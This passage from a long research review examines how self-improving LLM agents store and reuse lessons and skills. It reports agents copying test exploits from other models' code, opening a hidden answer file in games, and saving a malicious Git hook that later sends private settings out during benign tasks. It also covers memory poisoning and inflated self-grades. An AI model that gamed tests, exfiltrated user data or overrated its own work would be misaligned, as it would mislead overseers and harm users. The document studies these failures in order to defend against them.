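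The proposed remedy, Execute-Distill-Verify, divides the work among three language models, none of which sees the correct answer. Two of them independently attempt each task twice. The third reads all four logs along with the task's rules and feedback, chooses the best attempt as a reference, and proposes one to three lessons. The first two models then review each proposal separately, with instructions to reject by default, and the system stores a lesson only if both approve.

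Zhu, Qi and colleagues compared this method with three others on online-shop customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. In direct self-reflection, the agent makes one attempt and writes its own lessons. ReasoningBank also uses one attempt, but has a model judge whether it succeeded before writing lessons. ReasoningBank's multi-attempt variant compares four attempts by the same model. Three annotators read the stored lessons alongside the original logs, without knowing which method had produced them, and decided by majority vote whether each lesson was a trap.

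| Method | Stored lessons that endorse an error | Correctness rating (1 to 5) | Tokens used to build the memory | Shop tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct self-reflection | 22% | 3.5 | 1.00 | 82.9% |
| ReasoningBank | 16% | 3.8 | 1.10 | 83.3% |
| ReasoningBank, four attempts | 11% | 4.0 | 1.63 | 86.0% |
| Execute-Distill-Verify | 5% | 4.5 | 1.85 | 88.6% |

Token use is measured relative to direct self-reflection. The agent solved 82.2% of the tasks without any memory, so using a memory in which more than a fifth of the annotated lessons endorsed an error didn't lower its overall score.

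The trap figures come from a small sample, drawn only from shop tasks on which at least one attempt had failed, where errors are presumably more common. Zhu, Qi and colleagues don't report how many lessons they annotated for each method, so readers can't tell how much of the difference between 11% and 5% might be due to chance.

The scores in the table are for the same tasks the agents used to build the memory. In a further experiment covering the shop, an airline and a telephone company, the researchers built the memory from half the tasks and tested it on the other half. Agents solved 76.4% of the new tasks without memory, 76.5% with direct self-reflection and 85.1% with Execute-Distill-Verify. Only the lessons from Execute-Distill-Verify therefore helped noticeably on new tasks of the same kind.

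### What the reviewers catch

Zhu, Qi and colleagues tested the vote itself on a fixed set of proposed lessons that people had labelled correct or incorrect. Before review, 80% of the lessons were correct, compared with 96.5% of those that both models approved. The vote rejected 88% of the incorrect lessons, but it also discarded 18% of the correct ones.

The smallest set that fits all the reported percentages has 125 lessons, 100 of them correct. If the set was that size, one reviewer would have approved 10 of the 25 incorrect lessons and the other 8, with 3 approved by both. Unrelated mistakes would produce an overlap of about 3.2 lessons ($25 \times 0.40 \times 0.32$), so the reviewers apparently had few weaknesses in common. With counts this small, though, one or two more shared mistakes would change that conclusion.

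Removing the vote reduced the share of shop tasks the agent solved only slightly, from 88.6% to 87.1%. Adding a similar vote to the four-attempt version of ReasoningBank raised its score from 86.0% to 86.4%. Most of the advantage over direct self-reflection therefore seems to come from the earlier stages, in which different models attempt the task and a third compares the results.

The reviewers could also compare a proposed lesson with the shop's written rules, an advantage they wouldn't have against many loopholes. But if all four attempts had used the unfinished kernel, every log would show a correct output and a large speed-up. The reviewers read the logs but don't run anything, so they could object only by working out that half the threads can't cover the whole output. Running the lesson on a new task could supply evidence that the logs lack.

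The review prompt can also introduce errors. It presents the shop's policy and the stored lessons in a single block of text, so a reviewer might mistake an error in an old lesson for shop policy.

### Keeping, removing or correcting a wrong lesson

A false lesson does harm only if the agent follows it, so Zhu, Qi and colleagues tested whether agents do. They chose new shop tasks where the normal search had retrieved a confirmed trap. They ran the agent with the original lesson, with the lesson removed, and with its false claim corrected, and left the other retrieved lessons unchanged. The correction didn't include the answer to the new task. Annotators who didn't know which version the agent had received checked whether the agent repeated the lesson's error.

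| Lesson in the prompt | Runs | Error repeated | Task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 60 | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 60 | 20% | 65% |

The lesson made the error more common, but the agent also made it in 30% of runs without the lesson. The lesson may have recorded a mistake that models tend to make anyway. That could explain why correcting the lesson worked better than deleting it, because a correction warns the agent about an error it might make unprompted.

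The 60 runs may include repeats of the same task, and Zhu, Qi and colleagues don't report how many different tasks they used. They also chose cases in which the agent had already retrieved a false lesson. The results therefore show that such a lesson can change what an agent does, but not how much damage false lessons do across all tasks.

### What repeated rewriting keeps

Developers often ask models to shorten stored skills, update them or adapt them to another agent, and in many cases they don't test the result. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, studied what happens when a model repeatedly revises skills this way.

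Human experts wrote the original skills. Each of six models received a skill and a one-sentence description of its topic, with instructions to identify problems and improve the text. The model then kept revising its own version, for 30 rounds in all, without attempting a task or receiving any feedback. Agents running on the same model then used the rewritten skills.

On SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks ranging from office work to software engineering, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 percentage points after one rewrite and by 14.6 after 30. On a set of logic questions, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, the same as with no skill. On medical calculations, it fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, slightly below the 81.1% the models achieved without a skill.

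Guo and colleagues suspected that the models were replacing the experts' advice with their own. To test this, they had a model write ten skills unaided, from the topic sentence alone. They then split each expert skill into items, such as a paragraph or a list entry, and had a language model count how many of the ten unaided skills stated the same thing. After 30 rewrites, 84.2% of the items found in all ten unaided skills had survived, but only 23.1% of those found in none. The pattern was similar when two other models repeated the judgments on a sample of the tasks.

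The rewrites tend to keep what the model would have written anyway. That isn't quite the same as what it believes, since a model may accept a fact that it wouldn't produce unprompted. Of the unfamiliar items lost in the first rewrite, only 6% were present after the thirtieth, compared with 30% of the other lost items.

Restoring the lost text showed that these items mattered. On SkillsBench, the pass rate was 40.2% with the original skills and 25.7% after 30 rewrites. Restoring only the lost items that the model never wrote unaided raised it to 34.5%, while restoring only the other lost items raised it to 30.1%. The amount of text doesn't seem to explain the difference. When Guo and colleagues deleted similar numbers of words from the original skills, removing unfamiliar items lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points, and removing familiar ones changed it by less than a point. They ran this deletion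 test with only two of the models.

Written rules degraded even more. Guo and colleagues had two models rewrite the airline and shop policies from τ²-bench, the benchmark that Zhu, Qi and colleagues used. After 30 rounds, the pass rate fell from 64.0% to 25.6% for one model and from 72.6% to 18.9% for the other. A reviewer who judged new lessons by such a policy would be using a damaged standard.

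It may be better not to rewrite an expert's text. Guo and colleagues left the original skills intact, marked the items that the model hadn't written unaided, and told the agent to follow those items as written. This raised the average pass rate on SkillsBench by 4.8 points.

The experiment began with expert skills, so it mostly shows how good advice disappears. Rewriting might also remove some bad advice. For example, the false rule to launch half the usual number of threads might not last, because a model writing about graphics chips unaided is unlikely to recommend it. But the conditions that limit a lesson to particular cases are often just as unfamiliar to the model, so rewriting would tend to remove them too. The false lessons most likely to survive are those that sound like ordinary good advice, such as reordering the steps and trying again.

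## Do agents follow bad lessons on later tasks?

A stored wrong lesson does harm only if the agent retrieves it during a later task and follows it. Even then, the agent might have made the same mistake without the lesson.

Let $w$ be the chance that the memory holds a wrong lesson relevant to the task, and $r$ the chance that the agent retrieves it if it is there. Let $q$ be the chance of an error with the lesson in the prompt, and $b$ the chance of the same error without it. The agent sees the lesson on a fraction $wr$ of tasks, so

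$$P(\text{error}) = (1 - wr)\,b + wr\,q = b + wr\,(q - b)$$

Very different agents can end up with the same error rate, as these invented figures show:

| Agent | $w$ | $r$ | $q$ | $b$ | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores many wrong lessons but rarely retrieves them | 90% | 20% | 50% | 0% | 9% |
| Stores few wrong lessons but follows most that it sees | 20% | 50% | 90% | 0% | 9% |
| Stores no wrong lessons and makes the mistake unaided | 0% | – | – | 9% | 9% |

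Wiping the memory would fix the agents in the top two rows but not the one in the last. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to record what the agent stored and retrieved, and run the same task with and without the stored item.

Measuring how retrieved lessons affect an agent requires running the same tasks with and without them, because the agent chooses when to search. In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) gave 17 models a small library of coding skills and a tool for searching it. On one set of 80 short Python tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 6.2 percentage points higher on tasks where it retrieved a skill than on tasks where it didn't. But on the tasks where it retrieved a skill, it scored 15.6 points lower than it did on the same tasks without the library. Cho and Park attribute such reversals to models searching more often on easier tasks. The library was an ordinary one,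 so even skills that nobody meant to be wrong can make an agent fail.

Retrieving the right skill doesn't guarantee success either. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents sometimes used a suitable skill only superficially, and sometimes got help from a related skill other than the intended one.

### From a harmful request to a saved skill

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recorded skill writing, skill retrieval and harm separately. Its test environment, SkillMisevo-Gym, runs each task in a new container and discards the files, running processes and chat history when the task ends, keeping only the skill library. The library is therefore the only intended way for earlier tasks to affect an agent's behavior on later ones.

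The accompanying benchmark, SkillMisevo-Bench, has 25 episodes of 21 tasks each. In each episode, the agent does three malicious tasks, which ask for something harmful, then three related benign ones, and repeats this pattern until it has done nine of each. The learning method updates the library after every three tasks. The last three tasks are benign and run in a new session, using the final library without further updates.

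In one episode, a user asks the agent for a Git hook, a small script that runs automatically when a developer performs some action in Git, a version-control system. The hook should collect private settings from the developer's machine and send them to an outside address. The user also asks the agent to save this as the team's standard convention. The agent complies, and the learning method turns the record into a skill for synchronising settings.

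Much later, in the new session, a user asks for the team's standard hooks on a fresh copy of a project. The request doesn't mention sending anything out. An agent without the skill writes a hook that copies some local templates, but the agent with the skill retrieves it and writes a hook that sends the private settings out.

A benign task from the middle of the same episode shows why a success score could miss this. The agent had to write the set-up files for a software container, including the team's usual registration step. Without learning, it searched for the team's convention, found nothing and wrote no files. With the library, it completed the job but also added code that sent out the container's private settings.

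Mao and colleagues tested four agents: Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw. All four ran on the same language model, MiniMax-M2.7. Each worked with five published learning methods, and Hermes also with its own built-in one, which makes 21 combinations. These are the results before the team added SafeEvolve, its proposed safeguard:

| Step | Combinations out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Wrote at least one unsafe skill | 21 |
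| Retrieved an unsafe skill in the new session | 19 |
| Caused harm in the new session | 15 |

With a second judge from a different model family, the last figure was 14. Learning also raised the success rate on benign tasks in 15 combinations and the rate of completed harm on malicious tasks in 17. Anyone choosing a learning method by its benign success rate alone would have missed the added harm.

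The rate of harm depended heavily on the method. With EvoSkill, between 25.3% and 30.7% of new-session tasks ended in harm, depending on the agent, while with SkillOpt none did on any agent. On OpenClaw, however, SkillOpt had written unsafe skills that applied very broadly, but the agent never retrieved them. An evaluator who saw only the zero rate would have wrongly concluded that the skill library was safe.

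Some of the 15 positive results are also very small. For example, OpenClaw caused harm on 2 of 75 new-session tasks with a method called SkillsVote, and on 1 of 75 without learning.

### How far the library explains the harm

The main control, No Evolution, ran the same 21 tasks but never updated the library. Harm on benign tasks stayed near zero, so the requests alone weren't causing it. In another control, Mao and colleagues let the agents learn but replaced every malicious task with a benign one. Average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, while the agents completed about as many tasks as before. Most of the harm therefore came from learning from malicious tasks rather than from learning in general.

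The 1.5% is still above zero, and the figure was 5.3% with Hermes's built-in method. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also found that experience from purely benign tasks can make agents less safe in risky situations (*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*). They attribute this to the stored experience, which is mostly about completing tasks.

Language models judged the outcomes, so the team checked their verdicts against human labels. Three annotators labelled 450 runs without seeing the method names or the judges' verdicts. The main judge agreed with the majority of annotators on 93.3% of runs, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. It missed 18 harmful runs and wrongly flagged 12 harmless ones. The published precision and recall imply that about 270 of the 450 runs were harmless, so the judge wrongly flagged roughly 4% of those. The sample deliberately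 included borderline runs, and the judge probably errs less often on ordinary ones. Even so, a harm rate of 1% or 2% is too close to the judge's error rate to mean much, while rates of 25% to 30% are far above it.

The retrieval records have gaps. Codex with a method called AutoSkill retrieved an unsafe skill on 24.0% of new-session tasks but caused harm on 29.3%, so at least four of its 22 harmful tasks had no recorded unsafe retrieval. Mao and colleagues say that in one of these tasks, the skill reached Codex through its working context without a logged retrieval. A judge could also have rated an unsafe skill as safe.

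The team also varied the number of malicious tasks for two combinations, Claude Code with AutoSkill and Hermes with its own method. On average, harm in the new session rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine, so most of the increase came from the first three. But the 16.0% starting rate is hard to reconcile with the near-zero rate in the main control. Also, after the same number of malicious tasks, Claude Code with AutoSkill caused harm on 35% of new-session tasks in this experiment, compared with 16% in the main one. Malicious tasks clearly raise the risk, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

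These rates don't measure how often verifier loopholes lead to bad behaviour. The bad experience came from users who requested harm, and in the Git example the user also asked the agent to save it, whereas no user asks for an unfinished kernel. Mao and colleagues also built the benchmark from patterns that had already produced unsafe skills or harmful reuse in a preliminary search, so their tasks are more likely than ordinary ones to show the problem.

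Still, as with a faulty verifier, the feedback in this experiment favoured the wrong outcome, and both methods learned from it. SkillsVote learns from successes, and the researchers counted a completed harmful goal as a success. EvoSkill learns from failures, and they gave it the malicious tasks on which the agent had not completed the harm. The unsafe skills also came from tasks the agent had actually attempted, whereas in the attack described in *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025), an attacker's documents lead the agent to store invented successes. The experiment shows that an agent's own learning can carry a bad procedure into later work, but not how often this would happen with an exploit.

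### When the examples contain exploits

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, come closer to the loophole case. They started with a test for programming problems that submitted programs could manipulate into reporting a pass. They taught small open models about the test's weaknesses, then trained them on its results until the models regularly passed without solving the problem. They then showed the passing programs to other models without this training, as references for new problems.

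A stricter checker ran each new program outside the leaky test and compared its answers with the right ones. The researchers counted an exploit only if the program contained a known trick, passed the leaky test and failed the strict one. These are the shares of new programs that met all three conditions after a model had seen ten references:

| Model writing the new program | References mostly with the trick in a separate support file | References mostly with the trick in the solution itself |
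|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Reference code from small models that had skipped either stage of the training led to almost no exploits, so merely seeing another model's code wasn't the cause. Hu and colleagues suggest that the support file spread more easily because it looks like reusable test equipment, while the other trick looks unrelated to the problem. A skill writer looking for something general to save might choose the support file for the same reason.

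GPT-5.5 almost never copied an exploit in its first program. When that program failed and the model received the error report, it produced an exploit in 14.5% of cases after seeing three references and in 24.9% after seeing ten. An agent may therefore ignore a bad example until its honest attempts fail, which happens most on hard tasks.

Exploits also spread through written plans. Given a plan for each problem written by one of the trained models, Llama 3.3 70B produced an exploit on 16.0% of problems in a single attempt, although it had copied none from the support-file references. Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6.4%. Neither model produced any exploits when the plans came from an untrained model. The plans addressed the problem at hand while the reference programs came from other problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of text versus code. But it does show that a model can produce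 exploits from written plans even if it copies none from one set of reference programs.

In another experiment, the trained model and the untrained one solved the same problems and saved their programs and test results in a shared memory that the untrained model could consult later. Some models again copied the exploits, most often Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-235B. This closely resembles an agent learning from its own record, except that another model supplied the exploits and nobody distilled them into lessons.

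In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) let models find an exploit for themselves. The models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with the full history of earlier games in the prompt and the answer hidden in a file they could open. Two of the five models tested never opened the file. The other three often needed several games to discover it, but a model that had opened it once almost always did so again, because the history spared it the search. Since the whole history stayed in the prompt, the experiment didn't test whether the exploit would survive distillation or retrieval.

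### Lessons that could be garbled without much effect

Other experiments suggest that agents make little use of their lessons. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) damaged the contents of agents' memories and measured how much performance changed. They tested four memory systems, including ReasoningBank, with 13 language models and nine sets of tasks.

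The researchers emptied full records of past attempts, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. Separately, they emptied the condensed lessons, replaced them with irrelevant remarks or strings of symbols, or scattered meaningless error codes through the text.

| Change to the memory | Model and tasks | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated records in place of relevant ones | Qwen3-235B, household chores | 78.4% | 47.8% |
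| Steps of the records shuffled | GPT-5.2, household chores | 75.4% | 47.0% |
| Symbols in place of lessons | Qwen3-235B, household chores | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| The various changes to lessons | Claude Sonnet 4.6, factual questions | 53% | 47–56% |

There were only 100 factual questions, so differences of a few points on them could be due to chance. But the contrast between records and lessons appeared in several memory systems and in models of very different sizes.

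ReasoningBank stores only lessons, so full records couldn't have been crowding them out. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant remarks or symbols often made little difference. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a block of text there, whatever its content. So the gains that Ouyang and colleagues reported for ReasoningBank don't prove that the agent used what the lessons said.

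### Procedures, advice and examples

The damaged lessons gave the agents almost nothing wrong to do, so these results don't necessarily contradict the Git hook example. One replacement lesson was that literature has various genres. An agent can't make a mistake by following that, or by following a row of symbols. Where the researchers inserted error codes, much of the original advice was still readable. The experiments show that agents often don't need their lessons, but not whether they would follow a false lesson that was clear and plausible. When Zhu, Qi and colleagues removed or corrected false lessons about an online shop, agents repeated the errors less often.

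An unchanged average can also hide opposite effects. If a lesson helps an agent solve five tasks but makes it fail five others, removing the lesson leaves the score unchanged. Zhao, Wang and colleagues examined web tasks that an agent had solved without lessons but failed with them. In one, a user wanted to know the refund on a cancelled order, including shipping. The agent followed a stored lesson against opening an order's details if the total was already visible, and reported the wrong amount. Without the lesson, it opened the order and found the right amount. The researchers sorted such failures by cause but didn't report how common they were across all tasks.

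The form of the stored item probably explains much of the remaining difference. One lesson in these experiments was to look up the exact name when search results were ambiguous. A capable model might well do that unprompted, so losing the advice makes little difference, and $q$ is close to $b$ in the formula above. The settings skill, by contrast, contained instructions to write a particular script and send its output to a particular place, which the agent wouldn't otherwise have done. The later request was also for the team's own convention, which the agent couldn't have known without looking it up.

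*Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) compares runs of the same task with and without a skill, and shows how closely agents can follow a procedure. In one case, the agent copied a skill's template almost word for word. In another, the skill ended with an instruction to save and document the work, and the agent stopped there. Without the skill, it went on to do checks that the final tests depended on. A skill can therefore cause a failure by omitting a step, even if every step it includes is correct.

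Full records also influence agents because they show which actions are possible and in what order. An agent needs this information in an unfamiliar simulated house, but much less when answering a factual question. Agents that follow records closely can also repeat the mistakes in them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that errors in stored records spread to similar tasks when agents retrieved those records.

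This evidence suggests that the invented kernel lesson from earlier, "Launch half the usual number of threads", would be fairly dangerous because it is specific, easy to carry out and contrary to what a model would normally do. A vaguer lesson from the same run, such as "look for unnecessary work", would probably change very little. If the agent had saved the kernel's code instead of a lesson, it could still repeat the mistake by copying the code.

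## Do stored errors fade or multiply over many tasks?

Suppose an agent's memory contains one wrong lesson. The agent may then store 99 correct ones, so the wrong lesson makes up only 1% of the memory and rarely turns up in a search. Or it may follow the wrong lesson, pass the check again, and store a second wrong lesson like it.

Let $m$ be the average number of new wrong lessons that each wrong lesson leads to before it drops out of use. If $m$ is below 1, the chain from one error dies out after an average of $1/(1-m)$ wrong lessons, including the first, or two when $m = 0.5$. If $m$ is above 1, the number of wrong lessons grows until something stops it. Even then, they can become a smaller share of the memory if the agent stores correct lessons faster. Experiments so far have measured parts of this process, but not $m$ itself.

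### Mistakes that an agent overrates

Outside benchmarks, there is often no right answer available to score an attempt against, so many agents rely on a self-grade, the score that the agent or a closely related model gives the attempt. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that store this score with each memory and use it when they retrieve or read the memory later.

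They define the self-grade bias of memory $i$ as

$$b_i = r_i - U_i$$

where $r_i$ is the self-grade and $U_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with a self-grade of 0.8 therefore has a bias of 0.8. On factual questions, the three models they tested marked between 31% and 54% of their own wrong answers as correct.

Asadolahi and colleagues use the term Echo Gap for cases where wrong memories have a positive bias on average and the agent reuses the most overrated ones most often. If the agent retrieves memories by score, the second condition follows almost automatically, because a wrong memory's bias equals its score.

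To work out how much the inflation matters, they compare two versions of a memory with $W$ wrong items and $R$ correct ones. Correct items score 1 in both versions. Wrong items score 0 in the honest version and $b$ in the inflated one, where $b$ is at most 1. An item's influence is the probability that the agent retrieves it multiplied by the weight the agent then gives it. Inflation can raise either factor.

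For the effect on retrieval, suppose that the agent gives every retrieved item the same weight, and retrieves an item with score $Q$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q/T)$. The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the agent favours high scores, and a lower temperature favours them more. The wrong items then have these shares of the total influence:

$$\text{honest} = \frac{W}{W + R\,\exp(1/T)} \qquad \text{inflated} = \frac{W\exp(b/T)}{W\exp(b/T) + R\,\exp(1/T)}$$

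Dividing the inflated share by the honest one gives the amplification from retrieval:

$$A_{\text{ret}} = \exp(b/T)\,\frac{W + R\,\exp(1/T)}{W\exp(b/T) + R\,\exp(1/T)}$$

The fraction on the right is never more than 1, so the amplification can't exceed $\exp(b/T)$.

In a store of 10 wrong memories and 90 correct ones, with $b = 0.8$ and $T = 0.2$, each correct memory has a weight of $\exp(5)$, or about 148. Each wrong one has a weight of 1 in the honest version and $\exp(4)$, or about 55, in the inflated one. The wrong memories' share of the total weight grows about 52-fold, but only from 0.07% to 3.9%.

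The factor is so large because accurate scores would have left the wrong memories with almost no influence. Wrong memories make up 10% of the store, so they would have 10% of the influence if the agent ignored scores, which is more than they have with inflated scores. Under the theorem's assumptions, a wrong memory never scores higher than a correct one, so inflation can cancel the benefit of grading but can't raise the wrong memories' influence above 10%.

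Inflation can also work through trust. Many agents retrieve memories by similarity to the new task and don't use the score at that stage, so $A_{\text{ret}} = 1$. But the agent may still see the score next to the memory. If $\tau(Q)$ is the weight it gives a memory with score $Q$, inflation multiplies the influence of a wrong memory by

$$A_{\text{tr}} = \frac{\tau(b)}{\tau(0)}$$

For example, an agent might give a past answer marked "correct" three times the weight of one marked "incorrect". Marking a wrong answer as correct would then triple its influence. When both effects are present, the total amplification is $A_{\text{ret}} \times A_{\text{tr}}$.

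### A loop that levels off

The theorem compares two memories at a single moment, so it doesn't show that errors lead to more errors. Asadolahi and colleagues use a second model for that. In this model, wrong memories raise the agent's error rate, and some of the new errors enter the memory as trusted examples.

They estimated the model's parameters from an agent that answers questions by writing database queries in the language SQL. The questions came from BIRD, a benchmark with 1,534 of them in its development set. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past questions with their answers and self-grades. It was wrong 32% of the time when none of the four was a wrong answer marked correct, and 61% of the time when all four were. A straight line through the data gives an error rate of about

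$$x = 0.32 + 0.38\,p$$

where $p$ is the share of wrong answers among the memories the agent trusts. The self-grader marked 76% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones as correct. The share of wrong answers among newly trusted memories is therefore

$$\frac{0.76\,x}{0.76\,x + 0.90\,(1 - x)}$$

With a clean memory ($p = 0$), the formula gives 28%. Putting each result back in as $p$ gives 39%, 43% and 44%, and the values level off at about 45%. In this model, errors build on one another, but their share stops growing well below 100%. The actual figure was 42%. Asadolahi and colleagues treat this as evidence for the feedback, since the model predicts only 28% without it.

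But there is a simpler explanation: a lenient grader and hard questions are enough to produce the 42%. The same agent without memory was wrong on 47.6% of the questions. If the self-grader had been equally lenient with those answers, about 43% of the ones it marked correct would have been wrong. The 28% prediction starts from the agent's error rate on questions with clean retrieved memories, and those questions may have been easier.

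Difficulty could also explain part of the slope of 0.38. Similar questions tend to be hard for the same reasons, such as a confusingly organised database, so an agent that failed on the four nearest questions would be likely to fail on the next one even if it ignored its memory. The slope stayed positive when Asadolahi and colleagues looked separately at simple, moderate and challenging questions, but difficulty still varies within such broad classes.

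### Why a stronger judge may repeat the error

A second opinion could correct inflated scores, provided that it doesn't make the same mistakes. Suppose a verifier gives memory $i$ a score $V_i$, with an error of $\nu_i = V_i - U_i$. If the system moves the stored score a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the verifier's score, the remaining bias is

$$b_i' = (1-\alpha)\,b_i + \alpha\,\nu_i$$

When the verifier makes exactly the same error as the self-grader, $\nu_i = b_i$, and the bias is the same for every value of $\alpha$. Asadolahi and colleagues therefore require what they call error independence, which means that the verifier's scores must track the truth and its errors must not be correlated with the self-grade bias. Neither condition is enough alone. For example, a coin toss has errors that are uncorrelated with the agent's bias, but it gives no information about the answer.

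A stronger model can fail the second condition. If an agent answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia and marks its answer correct, a more capable model that makes the same mistake will approve it too. An atlas is a more useful check because its errors are unrelated to the agent's.

Asadolahi and colleagues tested several verifiers on a memory of factual answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. Before correction, the correlation between the stored scores and the truth was 0.22.

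| Verifier | Correlation of its scores with the truth | Correlation of its errors with the self-grade bias | Correlation of stored scores with the truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, sampled again | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| A verifier that looks up outside evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

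Adding judges didn't help much because their errors overlapped. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found the same problem in a larger panel. Its nine language models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item.

The factual memory was an unusually hard case for any judge. Only 15 of the 144 answers that Haiku had marked correct were right, and any judge's approvals are less reliable when right answers are rare. GPT-5.4 might do much better on a memory where most answers are right. The experiment shows that a stronger judge isn't automatically independent, but it doesn't show that outside models are always useless.

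### Correcting the grades without the answers

LUCID, the correction method that Asadolahi and colleagues propose, checks the database query itself for signs of error. It changes a memory's grade from correct to incorrect if the query crashes, takes too long, returns different results on identical runs, or returns nothing when the question should have an answer. It also does this if the query searches for a name that isn't in the question, since the name may have come from a similar question in memory. LUCID keeps the stored answer, so the agent can still see it, but as an example of a failure.

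These checks miss many wrong answers, but 90% of the memories they flag are wrong, and that precision matters more than catching every error. If demoting a good memory does as much harm as demoting a bad one does good, the method helps whenever more than half of the flagged memories are wrong.

Over two runs with different question orders, the agent answered 56.9% of the BIRD questions correctly with LUCID, 54.0% with uncorrected self-graded memory, and 52.4% with no memory. So inflated grades reduced the benefit of learning, but the agent still did better with a memory in which about two in five trusted answers were wrong than with no memory.

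LUCID's advantage over the uncorrected memory was 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other. Because the agents differed only in their stored grades, this is better evidence than the slope that wrong grades cause errors. But the experiment didn't include an agent with the same number of grades lowered at random, so some of the gain might have come from making the agent rely less on its memory in general.

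### How an error gets into a new lesson

An old lesson can lead to a new one even if the model that writes the new lesson never sees the old one. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. The old lesson leads the agent to take a wrong action, which is included in the record of the attempt. When a model later distils that record, it may describe the action as good practice. Deleting the old lesson then leaves both the record and the new lesson in place.

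The invented kernel rule from earlier could spread this way. Each time an agent follows the rule and the flawed harness passes the result, the log gains another fast, apparently correct kernel. A skill writer could then derive the same rule independently from that kernel. After a few rounds, the memory might hold several lessons that seem to confirm one another but all depend on the same flaw.

Wang and colleagues divide the process into three probabilities. Let $q$ be the chance that the records used to write a new lesson include an attempt made with a bad lesson in view, $\alpha$ the chance that the new lesson is then bad, and $\eta$ the chance that the system stores it. The chance that one round of writing adds a bad lesson of this kind is

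$$q \times \alpha \times \eta$$

With invented values of 40%, 50% and 90%, $\alpha$ is 18%. But $\alpha$ doesn't show that the old lesson made the new one bad, because a hard type of task could repeatedly produce bad lessons without any of them influencing the next.

To see whether bad lessons led to more bad lessons in practice, the researchers recorded each lesson's ancestors, the earlier lessons in view during the attempts it came from. They flagged a lesson as bad if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on household chores.

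That difference is weak evidence for reproduction. A good lesson may look harmful because the agent retrieves it mainly on hard tasks, and later lessons from those tasks would look harmful too. Wang and colleagues don't report how many lessons were in each group, and they describe the result as an association rather than a causal effect.

The grid-puzzle experiment by Zhang and colleagues tests more directly whether old lessons affect new ones. Letting GPT-5.4 see and rewrite its earlier lessons had cut its score from 70.0% to 43.2%. When it could see the earlier lessons but only add new ones, it scored 50.0%. Seeing the old lessons, without changing them, therefore accounted for most of the loss. The solutions behind the lessons were good, so the experiment shows how existing advice can make new advice worse, but it doesn't show how an exploit spreads.

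### Keeping the records and discarding the advice

Wang and colleagues propose a memory design called Anti-Persistence. The agent permanently stores what happened in each attempt and whether it succeeded. For a new task, it retrieves a few similar records, usually up to five. It either reads them directly or has a model turn them into advice that it discards after the task. The advice might be, for example, a plan based on past successes or a warning based on past failures. The agent chooses among these options by how well each has worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for those that need the extra model call.

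The researchers compared memory designs on household chores, online shopping and simulated science experiments. Each of three open models learned over ten rounds of 50 tasks, and they measured success on separate tasks that never updated the memory. These are averages over the nine combinations of model and benchmark:

| What the agent keeps | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |
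| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary advice discarded after each task | 59.9% |

Stored lessons helped on average compared with no memory, as the uncorrected memory did on BIRD, but adding lessons to the records lowered average success. When versions wrote the same kind of advice and differed only in whether they stored it, discarding the advice raised success in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points.

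Old errors that lead to new ones could explain this advantage, but so could stored advice that merely distracts the agent or doesn't fit the task. In a separate shopping experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the new design a fixed set of lessons that another model had reviewed, and success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Since the set never changed, the drop couldn't have come from lessons accumulating or leading to new stored ones.

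The design guarantees only that no advice stays in memory for direct reuse. Temporary advice can still be wrong, and the agent stores a record of what it does while following it. A later model may draw the same wrong conclusion from that record. The agent also relies on recorded outcomes to choose how to use its experience, so if a verifier loophole makes a bad approach look successful, the agent will tend to choose that approach again. An unfinished kernel could remain recorded as a success indefinitely, even without a written lesson.

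### Stores that end up mostly true or mostly false

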